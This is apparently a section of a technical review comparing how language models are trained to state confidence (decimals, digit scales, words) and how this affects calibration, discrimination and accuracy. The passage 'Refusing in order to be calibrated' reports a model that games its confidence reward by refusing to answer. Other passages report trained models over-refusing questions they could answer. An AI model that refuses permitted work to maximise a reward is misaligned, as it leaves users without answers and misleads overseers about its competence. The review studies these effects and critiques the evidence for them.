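Before any training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they were nearly as confident when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning struggles to correct this because, as with ConfTuner's loss, a value that the model rarely writes gets only a weak push. The method in the format comparison, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes confidence value i, uᵢ the average reward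 for doing so, and J the average reward over all values. The training then pushes the model's score for value i by an amount proportional to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between "0.95" and "0.30". The average reward is 0.65² = 0.42 higher for "0.30". If the model writes "0.30" half the time, the push towards it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.11. If it writes "0.30" 1% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42 = 0.004, about 25 times weaker. The model makes only eight attempts at each question, and a value with a probability of 1% appears at least once in 8% of these sets of eight.

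Reinforcement learning brought overall confidence closer to accuracy but made confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Across three methods, ECE during training fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. After RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

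#### The training examples

CalibSFT's targets weight success rate and correctness equally, so every right answer has a target above 0.5 and every wrong answer has one below 0.5. If the success rate counted for more, a right answer to a hard question could get a lower target than a wrong answer to an easy one. In a test on mathematics after SFT alone, AUROC was 0.797 with equal weights, 0.759 with three quarters of the weight on the success rate, 0.733 with the success rate alone, and 0.681 with correctness alone.

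Qwen3-8B gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues balanced the targets by drawing 349 responses for each of the 100 possible two-decimal values (0.50 cannot occur), which gave 34,900 examples. Without balancing, 76% of the trained model's stated confidences were at the extremes, compared with 14% after balancing.

Balancing did little to improve the model's scores at this stage. ECE was 0.142 with balancing and 0.164 without, but the unbalanced version had a better Brier score (0.166 versus 0.173) and AUROC (0.817 versus 0.799). The benefit of balancing is that reinforcement learning starts from a model that uses the whole scale.

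The loss leaves out wrong answers and their reasoning, and it gives the confidence the same weight as the reasoning and answer together. The table shows the results on mathematics when Wang and colleagues changed these choices.

| Reasoning and answers in the loss | Confidence labels in the loss | Weighting | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Every token equal | 0.277 | 0.617 |
| All | All | Half to confidence | 0.169 | 0.767 |
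| Right ones only | Right answers only | Half to confidence | 0.170 | 0.776 |
| Right ones only | All | Half to confidence | 0.142 | 0.799 |

The weighting of tokens made the largest difference. Xi and colleagues found that weighting every token equally did little harm on factual questions. The harm may be greater here because a response to a mathematics problem could be up to 8,192 tokens long, with only a few tokens for the confidence. Leaving out wrong reasoning but keeping the low confidence labels that follow it gave a further, smaller gain.

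#### Results by format

Wang and colleagues kept the training data fixed and wrote the same targets in steps of 0.01, in steps of 0.05, as digits from 0 to 9, or as "low", "medium" and "high". They then trained each model with RLCR. All the training questions were mathematical. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning. The first three rows are for models that went straight to reinforcement learning.

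| Training | Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR only | Low, medium, high | 0.177 | 0.736 | 0.241 | 0.642 |
| RLCR only | 0–9 | 0.147 | 0.790 | 0.263 | 0.670 |
| RLCR only | Decimals | 0.141 | 0.818 | 0.328 | 0.687 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Low, medium, high | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0–9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
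| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Steps of 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Steps of 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC in every format. After CalibSFT, expressing confidence in steps of 0.01 gave the best results on mathematics, while the 0–9 scale had the lowest ECE on the other questions.

That last result may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report two ECEs for what appears to be the same setup, decimals with RLCR only, and they differ by 0.016 on the other questions (0.312 and 0.328), slightly more than the 0.015 advantage of the 0–9 scale over steps of 0.01. AUROC varies less. Across three runs with steps of 0.01, its standard deviation was 0.002 on mathematics and 0.007 on the other questions. The AUROC gap between words and decimals is many times larger than that, but the gap between the two sizes of decimal step is not.

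Wang and colleagues attribute the low ECE of the finest scale to its precision, which lets confidence come closest to the true probability. Precision seems unlikely to be the only cause, because rounding a confidence to the nearest 0.05 changes it by at most 0.025, yet ECE on mathematics was 0.035 higher with steps of 0.05 than with the finest scale. The two models probably also learned somewhat different levels of confidence.

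They don't give accuracy for each format. Some of the differences in ECE could therefore come from changes in the answers.

#### The values assigned to the words

Because "high" counts as only 0.75, the confidence of a model that uses the three words is capped at 75%. The cap matters most on easy questions. The model trained to give confidence in steps of 0.01 got 95% of the answers right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 90% on MATH-500. At the same accuracy, a model capped at 0.75 would have an ECE of at least 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.15 on MATH-500. Those two benchmarks alone would add at least 0.04 to its average ECE over the eight benchmarks.

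On hard questions the same limit lowers ECE. With RLCR only, the model that used decimals was right on about 44% of the non-mathematical questions and badly overconfident. At that accuracy, a model that always wrote "high" would have an ECE of 0.31, while one that always wrote "0.95" would have an ECE of 0.51. This is probably why, among the models that skipped CalibSFT, the one that used words had the lowest ECE on these questions. It also had the lowest AUROC, so its confidence was the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

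#### The part that ties play

AUROC doesn't depend on the values assigned to the words. Decimals have the highest AUROC, followed by the 0–9 scale and then words, on both groups of questions and with or without CalibSFT.

Ties can explain much of why word labels have a lower AUROC than finer scales. Suppose a model labels 80% of its right answers "high", 15% "medium" and 5% "low", and labels 30% of its wrong answers "high", 30% "medium" and 40% "low". If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right answer has the higher label 62% of the time and the lower label 7.5% of the time. The other 30.5% are ties, so AUROC is 0.62 + 0.305/2 = 0.77. If a finer scale broke the ties and ranked 70% of those pairs correctly, AUROC would be 0.83. After CalibSFT, the measured gap between words and steps of 0.01 was 0.067 on mathematics and 0.036 elsewhere.

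The three words also make the training labels worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. "Medium" covers targets from one third to two thirds, which includes right answers to questions with a success rate below one third and wrong answers to questions with a success rate of two thirds or more. In the balanced training set, 32 of the 100 targets become "medium", and half of those are for right answers. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.95 on its own training set. On the 0–9 scale, perfect reproduction would give an AUROC of 1, because every right answer gets at least a 5 and every wrong answer at most a 4.

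The 0–9 scale nevertheless had an AUROC about 0.02 lower than decimals did. Rounding to ten levels should lower AUROC by less than 0.01 if the probabilities are spread evenly, but it lowers it more on a benchmark such as GSM8K, where a good model should give nearly every answer an 8 or a 9. Using integers may also matter in itself, since Guo and colleagues got worse results with integers than with decimals in their reinforcement learning.

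Ten confidence levels can carry enough information if confidence is computed from more than the one label the model prints. Wang and colleagues also computed confidence from the model's probabilities for the first digit after "0.", a form of expected-value decoding over ten levels. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.863, using the printed number, to 0.877.

#### How much comes from reinforcement learning

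The format also affects reinforcement learning directly. If the model has only three confidence words, eight attempts at a question can contain at most three different confidences, which leaves fewer alternatives to compare by reward. Reinforcement learning may also shift the range of probabilities that each word covers. If the words are scored as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, a squared-error reward favours "medium" for probabilities between 0.375 and 0.625, a narrower range than the SFT labels used.

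The comparison includes no results by format after SFT alone. With steps of 0.01, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.799 on mathematics and 0.612 on the other questions, where the original model had 0.657. Reinforcement learning raised CalibSFT's AUROCs to 0.863 and 0.713. Outside mathematics, discrimination therefore improved over the original model only after reinforcement learning, and the differences between formats there may also have arisen in that stage.

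### Numbers and terms in CalibRAG

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) made the third comparison in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents from a search to use in its answer. Their method, CalibRAG, takes confidence from a separately trained predictor, but they also tested models that write their own confidence as a continuous number from 0 to 100, an integer from 0 to 10, or a term such as "Doubtful" or "Likely".

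On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.32 with the continuous number and 0.16 with each of the two coarse formats. These models were most likely fine-tuned, because Jang and colleagues describe the results in the caption as an evaluation of fine-tuning, and the two coarse formats match baselines they fine-tuned for their main experiments. Their discussion is less clear, because they attribute the result to language models' difficulty interpreting numbers from 0 to 100 and cite studies of prompting.

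Accuracy was 43.6% with the continuous number and 45.0% with the integer. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 76% with the continuous number and 61% with the integer. On the longer, continuous scale, training may therefore have done less to correct the model's tendency to give high numbers. The comparison includes only accuracy and ECE, not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the continuous number was also worse for ranking answers.

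The main experiments of Jang and colleagues also compare the integer with the terms. The table shows averages over three runs on two sets of general questions, NQ and WebQA, with documents retrieved by keyword search.

| Test | Format | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0–10 | 0.192 | 0.675 | 0.229 | 34.4% |
| NQ | Terms | 0.453 | 0.571 | 0.436 | 39.4% |
| WebQA | 0–10 | 0.193 | 0.694 | 0.229 | 36.0% |
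| WebQA | Terms | 0.454 | 0.564 | 0.439 | 40.6% |

The two formats had been almost equal on MMLU, but here the terms were far worse. The values assigned to the terms could explain some of the difference in ECE, but not the difference in AUROC. Ties alone can't explain the AUROC gap either, since three evenly used levels should lower AUROC by about 0.03 and the gap is more than 0.10. The model seems to have learned the terms less well than the integers, at least for these questions.

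The format could also change the answers. In these experiments, one model writes a passage of guidance with a confidence label, and a second model, acting as the user, reads both and chooses an answer. The second model may accept guidance labeled "Likely" that it would have rejected if labeled "4". Accuracy was about five points higher with terms than with numbers, so the two formats were scored on different sets of right and wrong answers.

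### Hedges compared with a separate predictor

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also compares confidence expressed in numbers and in words, but its numbers come from a separate regression model, so the method changes along with the format. It measures faithfulness, or how closely the expressed confidence matches the language model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

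The numeric version scored slightly higher than the trained hedges on three sets of factual questions. The paper suggests that this may be because numbers are easier to score, since a number can be compared directly with the reference value, while a hedge must first be converted to a number. It concludes that the two forms are similarly hard to learn and generalize similarly well.

The two hedged versions come closer to differing only in format. Hedges woven into the answer scored between 0.76 and 0.78, and hedges placed after it scored 0.73 or 0.74. Chaudhry and colleagues had found the lowest calibration error with the phrase after the answer. Both results can be true, because a hedge may closely match the model's own confidence even when that confidence predicts accuracy poorly.

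### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. The confidence words stood for probabilities from 10% to 90% in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, and from 25% to 75% in those of Wang and colleagues. Such limits improve ECE and the Brier score when a model is confident and wrong, but worsen them when it is confident and right, so which format scores better depends on how hard the test questions are. A fairer comparison would set each label's value to the accuracy of the answers given that label on a separate set of questions, but none of these studies did this.

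AUROC avoids this problem, and the results that include it are more consistent. Wang and colleagues found better discrimination with numbers than with words throughout, and so did Jang and colleagues on NQ and WebQA. Words did as well as numbers or better with GPT-3 and on MMLU, but those comparisons used ECE, the Brier score or similar measures.

CalibSFT also used more training examples per label, with 349 for every value on its finest scale, whereas GPT-3 was trained on an average of about 27 per percentage and far fewer for some. This could explain why steps of 0.01 worked well for Wang and colleagues while percentages were unreliable on GPT-3. Testing this explanation would require varying the number of examples per label within each format.

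Reinforcement learning may also have increased the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for fine scales. Without reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between a continuous number and four levels, and Li and colleagues found only a marginal advantage for percentages over a 0–9 scale.

Finally, most of these tests used questions unlike those in training. On such questions, a model's overall confidence can be far too high or too low in any format, so a format looks better if it happens to push confidence in the right direction. After CalibSFT and reinforcement learning, the best and worst formats differed in ECE by only 0.036 on the non-mathematical questions, and even the best had an ECE of 0.167. Adding CalibSFT before reinforcement learning made a much larger difference on these questions, lowering ECE by 0.146 in the format with steps of 0.01.

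## What the label does to the accuracy of answers

Training a model to write confidence labels can also change its answers. Accuracy fell by eight points when Hager and colleagues trained Llama on five confidence phrases, but rose by 23 points on MMLU in the study of Gemma 3 4B. The cause of the change depends on where the label is placed, which answers the training examples contain, and whether the model is allowed to refuse.

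### How a label can change an answer

When the label comes before the answer, the model generates its answer with the label already in the text. Suppose a model has learned the following probabilities for the question about Henry I's birthplace.

| Answer | With "high" | With "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Kent | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Several other counties | 0 | 0.20 |

With greedy decoding and the answer first, the model writes "Yorkshire" (total probability 0.45), which is correct, and then "high". With the label first, it writes "low" (total probability 0.65) and then "Kent", the most probable answer after "low". Changing the order makes the answer wrong even though the probabilities are the same.

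This happens because "low" goes mostly with wrong answers in the example, as it does when each label reflects whether a single answer is correct. If the label instead reflects the success rate on a question, right and wrong answers to that question carry the same label, so training on it does much less to make the model favor one answer over another. The effect should also be weak if all the training answers are right, because even a doubtful label is then followed by a right answer.

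Training a model to write a confidence label after its answer can affect the answer, because the weights that training adjusts to produce the label also produce the answer. The label itself cannot condition the answer, because the model generates the answer first.

Wrong answers in the training data can also lower accuracy, because SFT teaches a model to imitate them. This probably explains much of the accuracy that Instruct-T5 lost when Hager and colleagues added wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues keep wrong answers out of the loss in CalibSFT for this reason. A model trained to express doubt may also learn to refuse. Many training sets pair the hardest questions with "I don't know", and a model that learns to refuse too often gives fewer right answers, even if it is as accurate as before on the questions it does answer.

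### Percentages and phrases before the answer

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) compared numeric and verbal confidence written before the answer. It used confidence to try to teach models to refuse questions they can't answer. The models it tested are now several generations old.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, half of which the model had originally answered correctly. They sampled ten answers to each question. The training example contained a right answer if at least one of the ten was right, and a refusal otherwise. In two versions of the training data, a statement of confidence came before the right answer, based on the share of the ten answers that were right. One version used percentages and the other used five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that".

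The table includes a second test set, Non-AmbigQA, whose questions each have a single clear answer. "Lost to refusal" is the share of the untrained model's right answers that the trained model replaced with a refusal. The training data for plain fine-tuning gave the answer key's answers to questions the model could not answer, and contained no refusals.

| Training | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Lost to refusal | Accuracy, Non-AmbigQA | Lost to refusal |
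|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.71% | 0% | 49.63% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.47% | 0% | 45.16% | 0% |
| Refusals, no confidence | 71.30% | 9.94% | 47.51% | 9.80% |
| Refusals and percentages | 69.80% | 12.38% | 47.02% | 12.22% |
| Refusals and phrases | 73.34% | 10.68% | 49.54% | 13.62% |

The model trained on phrases was 3.5 points more accurate than the one trained on percentages on TriviaQA, and 2.5 points more accurate on Non-AmbigQA. The test sets have 9,960 and 5,325 questions respectively, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these gaps. But there appears to be only one training run per format, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

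#### How much refusals explain

The percentages model refused more often on TriviaQA, which lowers its accuracy. Of the 73.71% of questions that the untrained model got right, the percentages model refused 12.38%, which lowers its accuracy by at most 9.1 points. The other model refused 10.68% of them, which lowers its accuracy by at most 7.9 points. The difference is 1.3 points, about a third of the accuracy gap between the two models. The percentages model also refused slightly more of the questions that the untrained model got wrong. If it could have answered all of these correctly, which is unlikely, those refusals would explain roughly another 0.6 points.

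On Non-AmbigQA, refusals explain none of the gap, because the phrases model was more accurate even though it refused more of the questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

Even these estimates are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the right answer, even when it also contains a refusal. On 1,000 easy questions that the untrained model always got right, the percentages model refused 5.1% and scored 96.0%, so at least 1.1 points of that score must come from responses that contained both a refusal and the right answer.

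Most of the difference between the formats comes from the other answers. On TriviaQA, the phrases model lost up to 7.9 points to refusals, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so other changes must have added about 7.5 points. These could be right answers to questions that the untrained model got wrong, or refusals that contained the right answer. The percentages model gained only 5.2 points in the same way.

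#### Other differences between the two formats

The appendix shows that the numeric and verbal labels also differ in length and structure. The numeric label puts a separate sentence of 22 or 23 words before the answer. It begins "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly" and continues with a stock clause about the model's understanding and knowledge. The verbal labels are phrases of four to eight words that lead straight into the answer. A fair test would have used a numeric label as short as "90% sure:".

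Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the accuracy of the model trained with phrases. Writing a prefix gives the model more computation before it answers, and expressing confidence may reduce the harm from training on facts the model barely knows. Neither reason explains the gap between the formats. The numeric statement is longer and also expresses confidence, yet the model that used it was less accurate than the one trained on refusals without expressions of confidence. The numeric format's long stock clause might itself reduce accuracy, because the answer makes up a smaller share of the loss in a longer example when every token counts equally.

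They did not measure calibration, which they describe as outside their scope. The phrases model may have been more accurate and still have labeled its wrong answers "absolutely certain".

#### Other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with phrases on five more models, but they did not repeat the experiment with percentages. The last column gives the largest drop in TriviaQA accuracy that refusals could have caused, calculated as above.

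| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, phrases | Possible loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 69.07% | 68.12% | 7.9 points |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 73.71% | 73.34% | 7.9 points |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 84.55% | 83.10% | 5.5 points |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 41.93% | 38.24% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 44.43% | 49.60% | 6.3 points |
| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 58.86% | 51.24% | 9.3 points |

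With phrases as labels, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on all three LLaMA models, but the changes on the other models ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 5.2. Wherever accuracy fell, refusals alone could account for the whole drop. The table includes no runs with numeric labels, so it can't show whether the advantage of phrases over percentages holds for models other than LLaMA2-Chat-13B.

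#### When doubt becomes refusal

A confidence label can also prevent refusals by giving the model another way to express doubt. Yang and colleagues trained a version without labels, using each of the ten sampled answers to a question as a separate example and replacing the wrong ones with refusals. A question the model gets right four times out of ten then appears with four answers and six refusals, so the model will tend to refuse it under greedy decoding. In the versions with confidence labels, the same question always appears with an answer and an expression of doubt.

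Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the training data. The model trained without confidence labels then refused 45% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The model trained with confidence phrases refused 5% of those questions, and its accuracy fell to 48.8%.

### Training only the confidence

The effect through shared weights is easiest to see when the loss contains no answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models with a loss that counted only the confidence tokens. Each model reasoned about a problem, answered it, and then stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The target confidence was the success rate over ten samples. Training used about 750 problems from GSM8K. The models were tested on GSM8K and on two kinds of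 problems that were not in the training set, harder mathematics and multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Tokens per response, before | Tokens per response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% | 69.6% | 250 | 292 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 |
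| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 445 | 478 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% | 56.8% | 106 | 115 |

Accuracy rose in all six tests, even though the training never rewarded correct answers. The responses also became longer, and those with the lowest confidence were the longest. On GSM8K, the share of Llama's responses that included some checking, such as a recalculation, rose from less than 1.5% to about 20%.

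Jang and colleagues interpret this as the model checking its work when it is uncertain. The link between length and confidence is weak evidence for that, because hard problems take longer to solve and also deserve less confidence. In a more informative run with random labels, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 2.1 points lower than with correct labels and its responses were 49 tokens shorter, so most of the gains in accuracy and length depended on the labels being right. One possible explanation is that training strengthens an internal signal of likely error, which the model needs to write "20", and that this signal also makes "let me double-check" more probable earlier in the response.

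The gains on GSM8K are small enough to be chance. With 1,320 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.8 points if their results are independent. The 15-point gain on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance, but there is no random-label run on MATH-500, so the gain could have come from the confidence targets or from some other effect of fine-tuning.

The stated confidence can also raise accuracy by triggering a second attempt. Jang and colleagues asked Llama for its confidence before it reasoned, and when the answer was 30 or lower, they told the model to try a different approach. Their figures imply about 106 more right answers on the 226 such questions, which would add eight percentage points to accuracy on the whole test. They don't compare this with asking the same questions again, which might also have corrected some of the answers.

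### Right and wrong answers in the Gemma study

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* is closer to ordinary SFT because the loss includes both the answers and the confidence. It began as a pre-registered study, with the method and success criteria fixed before the evaluation. The training set for Gemma 3 4B came from 2,000 TriviaQA questions with ten sampled answers each. The percentage in each label depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

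The training set included only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low confidence targets, and most of the remaining labels were "95%". The trained model wrote very high confidence on 98% of the test questions, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. This was a failure under the criteria set in advance, and the plan was to stop.

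*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* then reports a second, unplanned attempt with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on TriviaQA rose to 0.774, but the model wrote "5%" for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and "95%" for 498. The answers marked "5%" were right 22% of the time and those marked "95%" were right 77% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. In the training data, 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten, so the model had few examples in between.

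#### Accuracy on TriviaQA

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 0.554 |
| Right answers only | 49.6% | 0.509 |
| Right and wrong answers | 49.7% | 0.774 |

Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points in both versions, so imitating wrong answers is probably not the main cause, although an effect of three or four points could have gone unnoticed with 1,000 test questions. Training on wrong answers did lower Instruct-T5's accuracy, but the wrong answers in Gemma's training data were the ones it already gave most often, so training on them may have changed little.

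Something else in the fine-tuning must have lowered accuracy, and the confidence labels are only one possible cause. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini similar training, and its accuracy hardly changed. Gemma is much smaller, and the plan fixed the training settings in advance, without tuning. The accuracy of a control model trained on shuffled labels could have separated the effect of the labels from that of fine-tuning in general, but the paper reports only that model's AUROC on TriviaQA.

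#### The gain on MMLU

The version trained on right and wrong answers made the 23-point gain on MMLU. The control with shuffled labels was trained on the same questions and answers, but its accuracy stayed near the untrained model's. At first sight, this is strong evidence that correct confidence labels improved the answers.

The evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the program could extract answers from only 66 of the control's 498 responses, compared with 470 for the model with correct labels. The reported accuracies match 364 right answers out of 470 and 37 out of 66, so they seem to leave out responses without an extracted answer. The table shows how much the missing answers could change the result.

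| Model | Reported | If all unreadable answers were wrong | If all were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Correct labels | 77.4% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Shuffled labels | 56.1% | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The control's accuracy could be almost anything. Its 66 readable answers come from the few long explanations in which the program found an answer, so they are not a random sample.

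The gain over the untrained model is at least 19 points whatever the missing answers were. Unreadable output can't explain it, because the program could read every response from the untrained model. However, 2,000 trivia questions are unlikely to have taught Gemma much about the subjects in MMLU, especially as its accuracy on trivia fell. The trained model answered in a new form, giving the letter and text of the chosen option and then its confidence, and this form may have drawn out knowledge that the model already had. The researcher also used a different extraction program for each model, and reports checking only the one for the untrained model.

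A model trained on the same answers with no confidence label and a control that keeps the answer format would help settle the question. The paper recommends repeating the experiment and suggests training the model to reproduce its original answers word for word before adding the confidence. If the answers stayed the same, accuracy could not change, and any improvement in AUROC would have to come from the confidence.

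### Before or after the reasoning

Chaudhry and colleagues found that calibration was better when the confidence phrase came after the answer, but they did not compare accuracy. Jang and colleagues did, and found that accuracy on GSM8K fell below the untrained model's when the confidence came before the reasoning. The drop was largest when only the confidence tokens counted in the loss. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's reasoning and answers made the drop smaller, but the penalty was not needed when the confidence came last.

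A likely reason is that a confidence written first depends only on the question. Training can then improve it without making any use of the reasoning, and nothing in the loss protects the reasoning from the changes to the weights. (The appendix leaves some doubt about this experiment, because the prompt it prints for confidence before reasoning puts the confidence last.)

#### A controlled comparison

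The best comparison of where to place the confidence is *CALIBER*, which uses reinforcement learning instead of SFT. It trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the same data and algorithm for every method. All the models first learned to write the required tags. The methods differed in where the confidence appeared and in its target, which was the correctness of the single answer, the success rate on the question, or the average of the two. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

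| Position | Target | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 30B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 30B | GPQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for confidence | – | 78.9% | 83.3% | 64.5% | 57.4% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| After | Single answer | 78.6% | 82.6% | 63.6% | 56.2% | 38.7% | 42.8% |
| After | Success rate | 79.3% | 82.7% | 65.2% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 58.8% |
| After | Average of both | 78.9% | 81.7% | 63.7% | 54.9% | 37.3% | 55.7% |
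| Before | Success rate | 80.1% | 82.8% | 64.7% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 61.4% |
| Before and after | Success rate, then single answer | 78.0% | 81.7% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 38.2% | 58.0% |

The two rows with the success rate as the only target can be compared directly, because they differ only in where the confidence appears. Accuracy was higher with the confidence first in five of the six columns and half a point lower in the sixth. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

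For the larger model, though, a label before the reasoning could hardly influence the answer, because it carried almost no information. The label's AUROC was 0.508 on mathematics and 0.495 on TriviaQA, and on mathematics the model apparently wrote nearly the same confidence every time. The 7B model provides better evidence, because its early confidence had an AUROC of 0.681 on mathematics. On all three tests, its accuracy was within a point of the version that gave its confidence last.

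The largest change in the table is the fall to 42.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The position of the label can't explain it, because two other methods that also put the confidence last scored 55.7% and 58.8%. The paper doesn't discuss the fall, which could be due to chance because each method was trained only once.

#### Confidence first in CoCA

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ConfTuner's, introduces CoCA, a method for training a model to state its confidence before it answers. CoCA also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards the confidence tokens for matching the success rate and the answer tokens for being right. The table compares CoCA with models the team trained for accuracy alone, with and without a prompt to state confidence first. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics.

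| Test | Size | Accuracy training, no stated confidence | Accuracy training, confidence first | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5B | 39.4% | 30.9% | 36.9% |
| Mathematics | 3B | 46.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics | 7B | 50.2% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Code | 1.5B | 57.2% | 39.0% | 46.7% |
| Code | 3B | 69.0% | 34.6% | 67.4% |
| Code | 7B | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Factual questions | 1.5B | 19.8% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
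| Factual questions | 3B | 26.0% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Factual questions | 7B | 31.4% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

Asking a small model to state its confidence before answering can greatly reduce its accuracy if it has not been trained to do so. The 3B model's accuracy on code halved. Some of this may come from malformed output, since small models often have trouble keeping to a required format. CoCA recovered most of the loss, but in eight of the nine rows it was still less accurate than the model that stated no confidence, usually by one to three points.

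The 7B version of CoCA was slightly more accurate than RLCR, which states its confidence last. CoCA scored 49.9% against RLCR's 49.0% on mathematics, 77.5% against 74.5% on code, and 29.0% against 25.2% on factual questions. The methods also differ in their targets and rewards, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of where confidence is stated than the one in *CALIBER*.

Li and colleagues separate the rewards to keep the confidence from interfering with the answers, but their test gives little sign that this protects accuracy. Accuracy on mathematics was 49.9% with separate rewards and 52.8% when both rewards applied to the whole response. On the other tests, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Separate rewards did produce confidence scores that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC on code of 0.74 instead of 0.52. The mathematics scores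 are noisy because two of the four benchmarks behind them, the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, have only 30 problems each. If the average weights the benchmarks equally, one more right answer on either competition moves it by 0.8 points.

#### Refusing in order to be calibrated

When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then for confidence alone, it stopped answering questions. When asked to find x from two parallel vectors, it gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that more information was needed. Its responses became much shorter while its reward for confidence increased.

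The formula for the reward explains why. For a stated confidence s, and a share p̂ of right answers among G attempts at the question, it is

reward = −(s − p̂)²

A model that always refuses has p̂ = 0, so it gets the maximum reward of 0 by stating a confidence of 0. A model that answers with a true success rate of p gets slightly less on average, −p(1 − p)/G, even if it states p exactly, because p̂ varies by chance. Refusing is therefore the surest way to be calibrated unless correct answers also earn a reward.

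SFT does not create this incentive, because its targets stay fixed while the model trains. A model can still learn to refuse through SFT, but only by imitating refusals in the data or through side effects of the weight updates. Fixed targets also mean that a confidence label that was accurate for the original model can become wrong if training changes its answers.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, avoid both problems by calculating the model's confidence separately instead of having the model write it. They freeze the original weights and add a small set of new ones, which calculate a numerical score from the question before the model answers. With the added weights switched off, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. Because the score is not part of the model's text, an application has to display it or turn it into words for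 the user.

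## Whether confidence in one format carries over to another

A developer who trains a model to state its confidence as a percentage may later want it to say "probably" in conversation, or to pass doubtful questions to a person. Whether the training helps with that depends on what it changed inside the model. The model may have a single estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, which it can report as a percentage, in words or by refusing to answer. Alternatively, each format may be a separate skill that relies on its own cues.

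The two views imply different results for a model that learns to give its confidence in percentages and then has to use words. If both formats express a single estimate and training makes that estimate more accurate, the words should improve too. Apart from ties, they should rank right answers above wrong ones almost as well as the percentages do. If the formats are separate skills, the words should be no more informative than before training.

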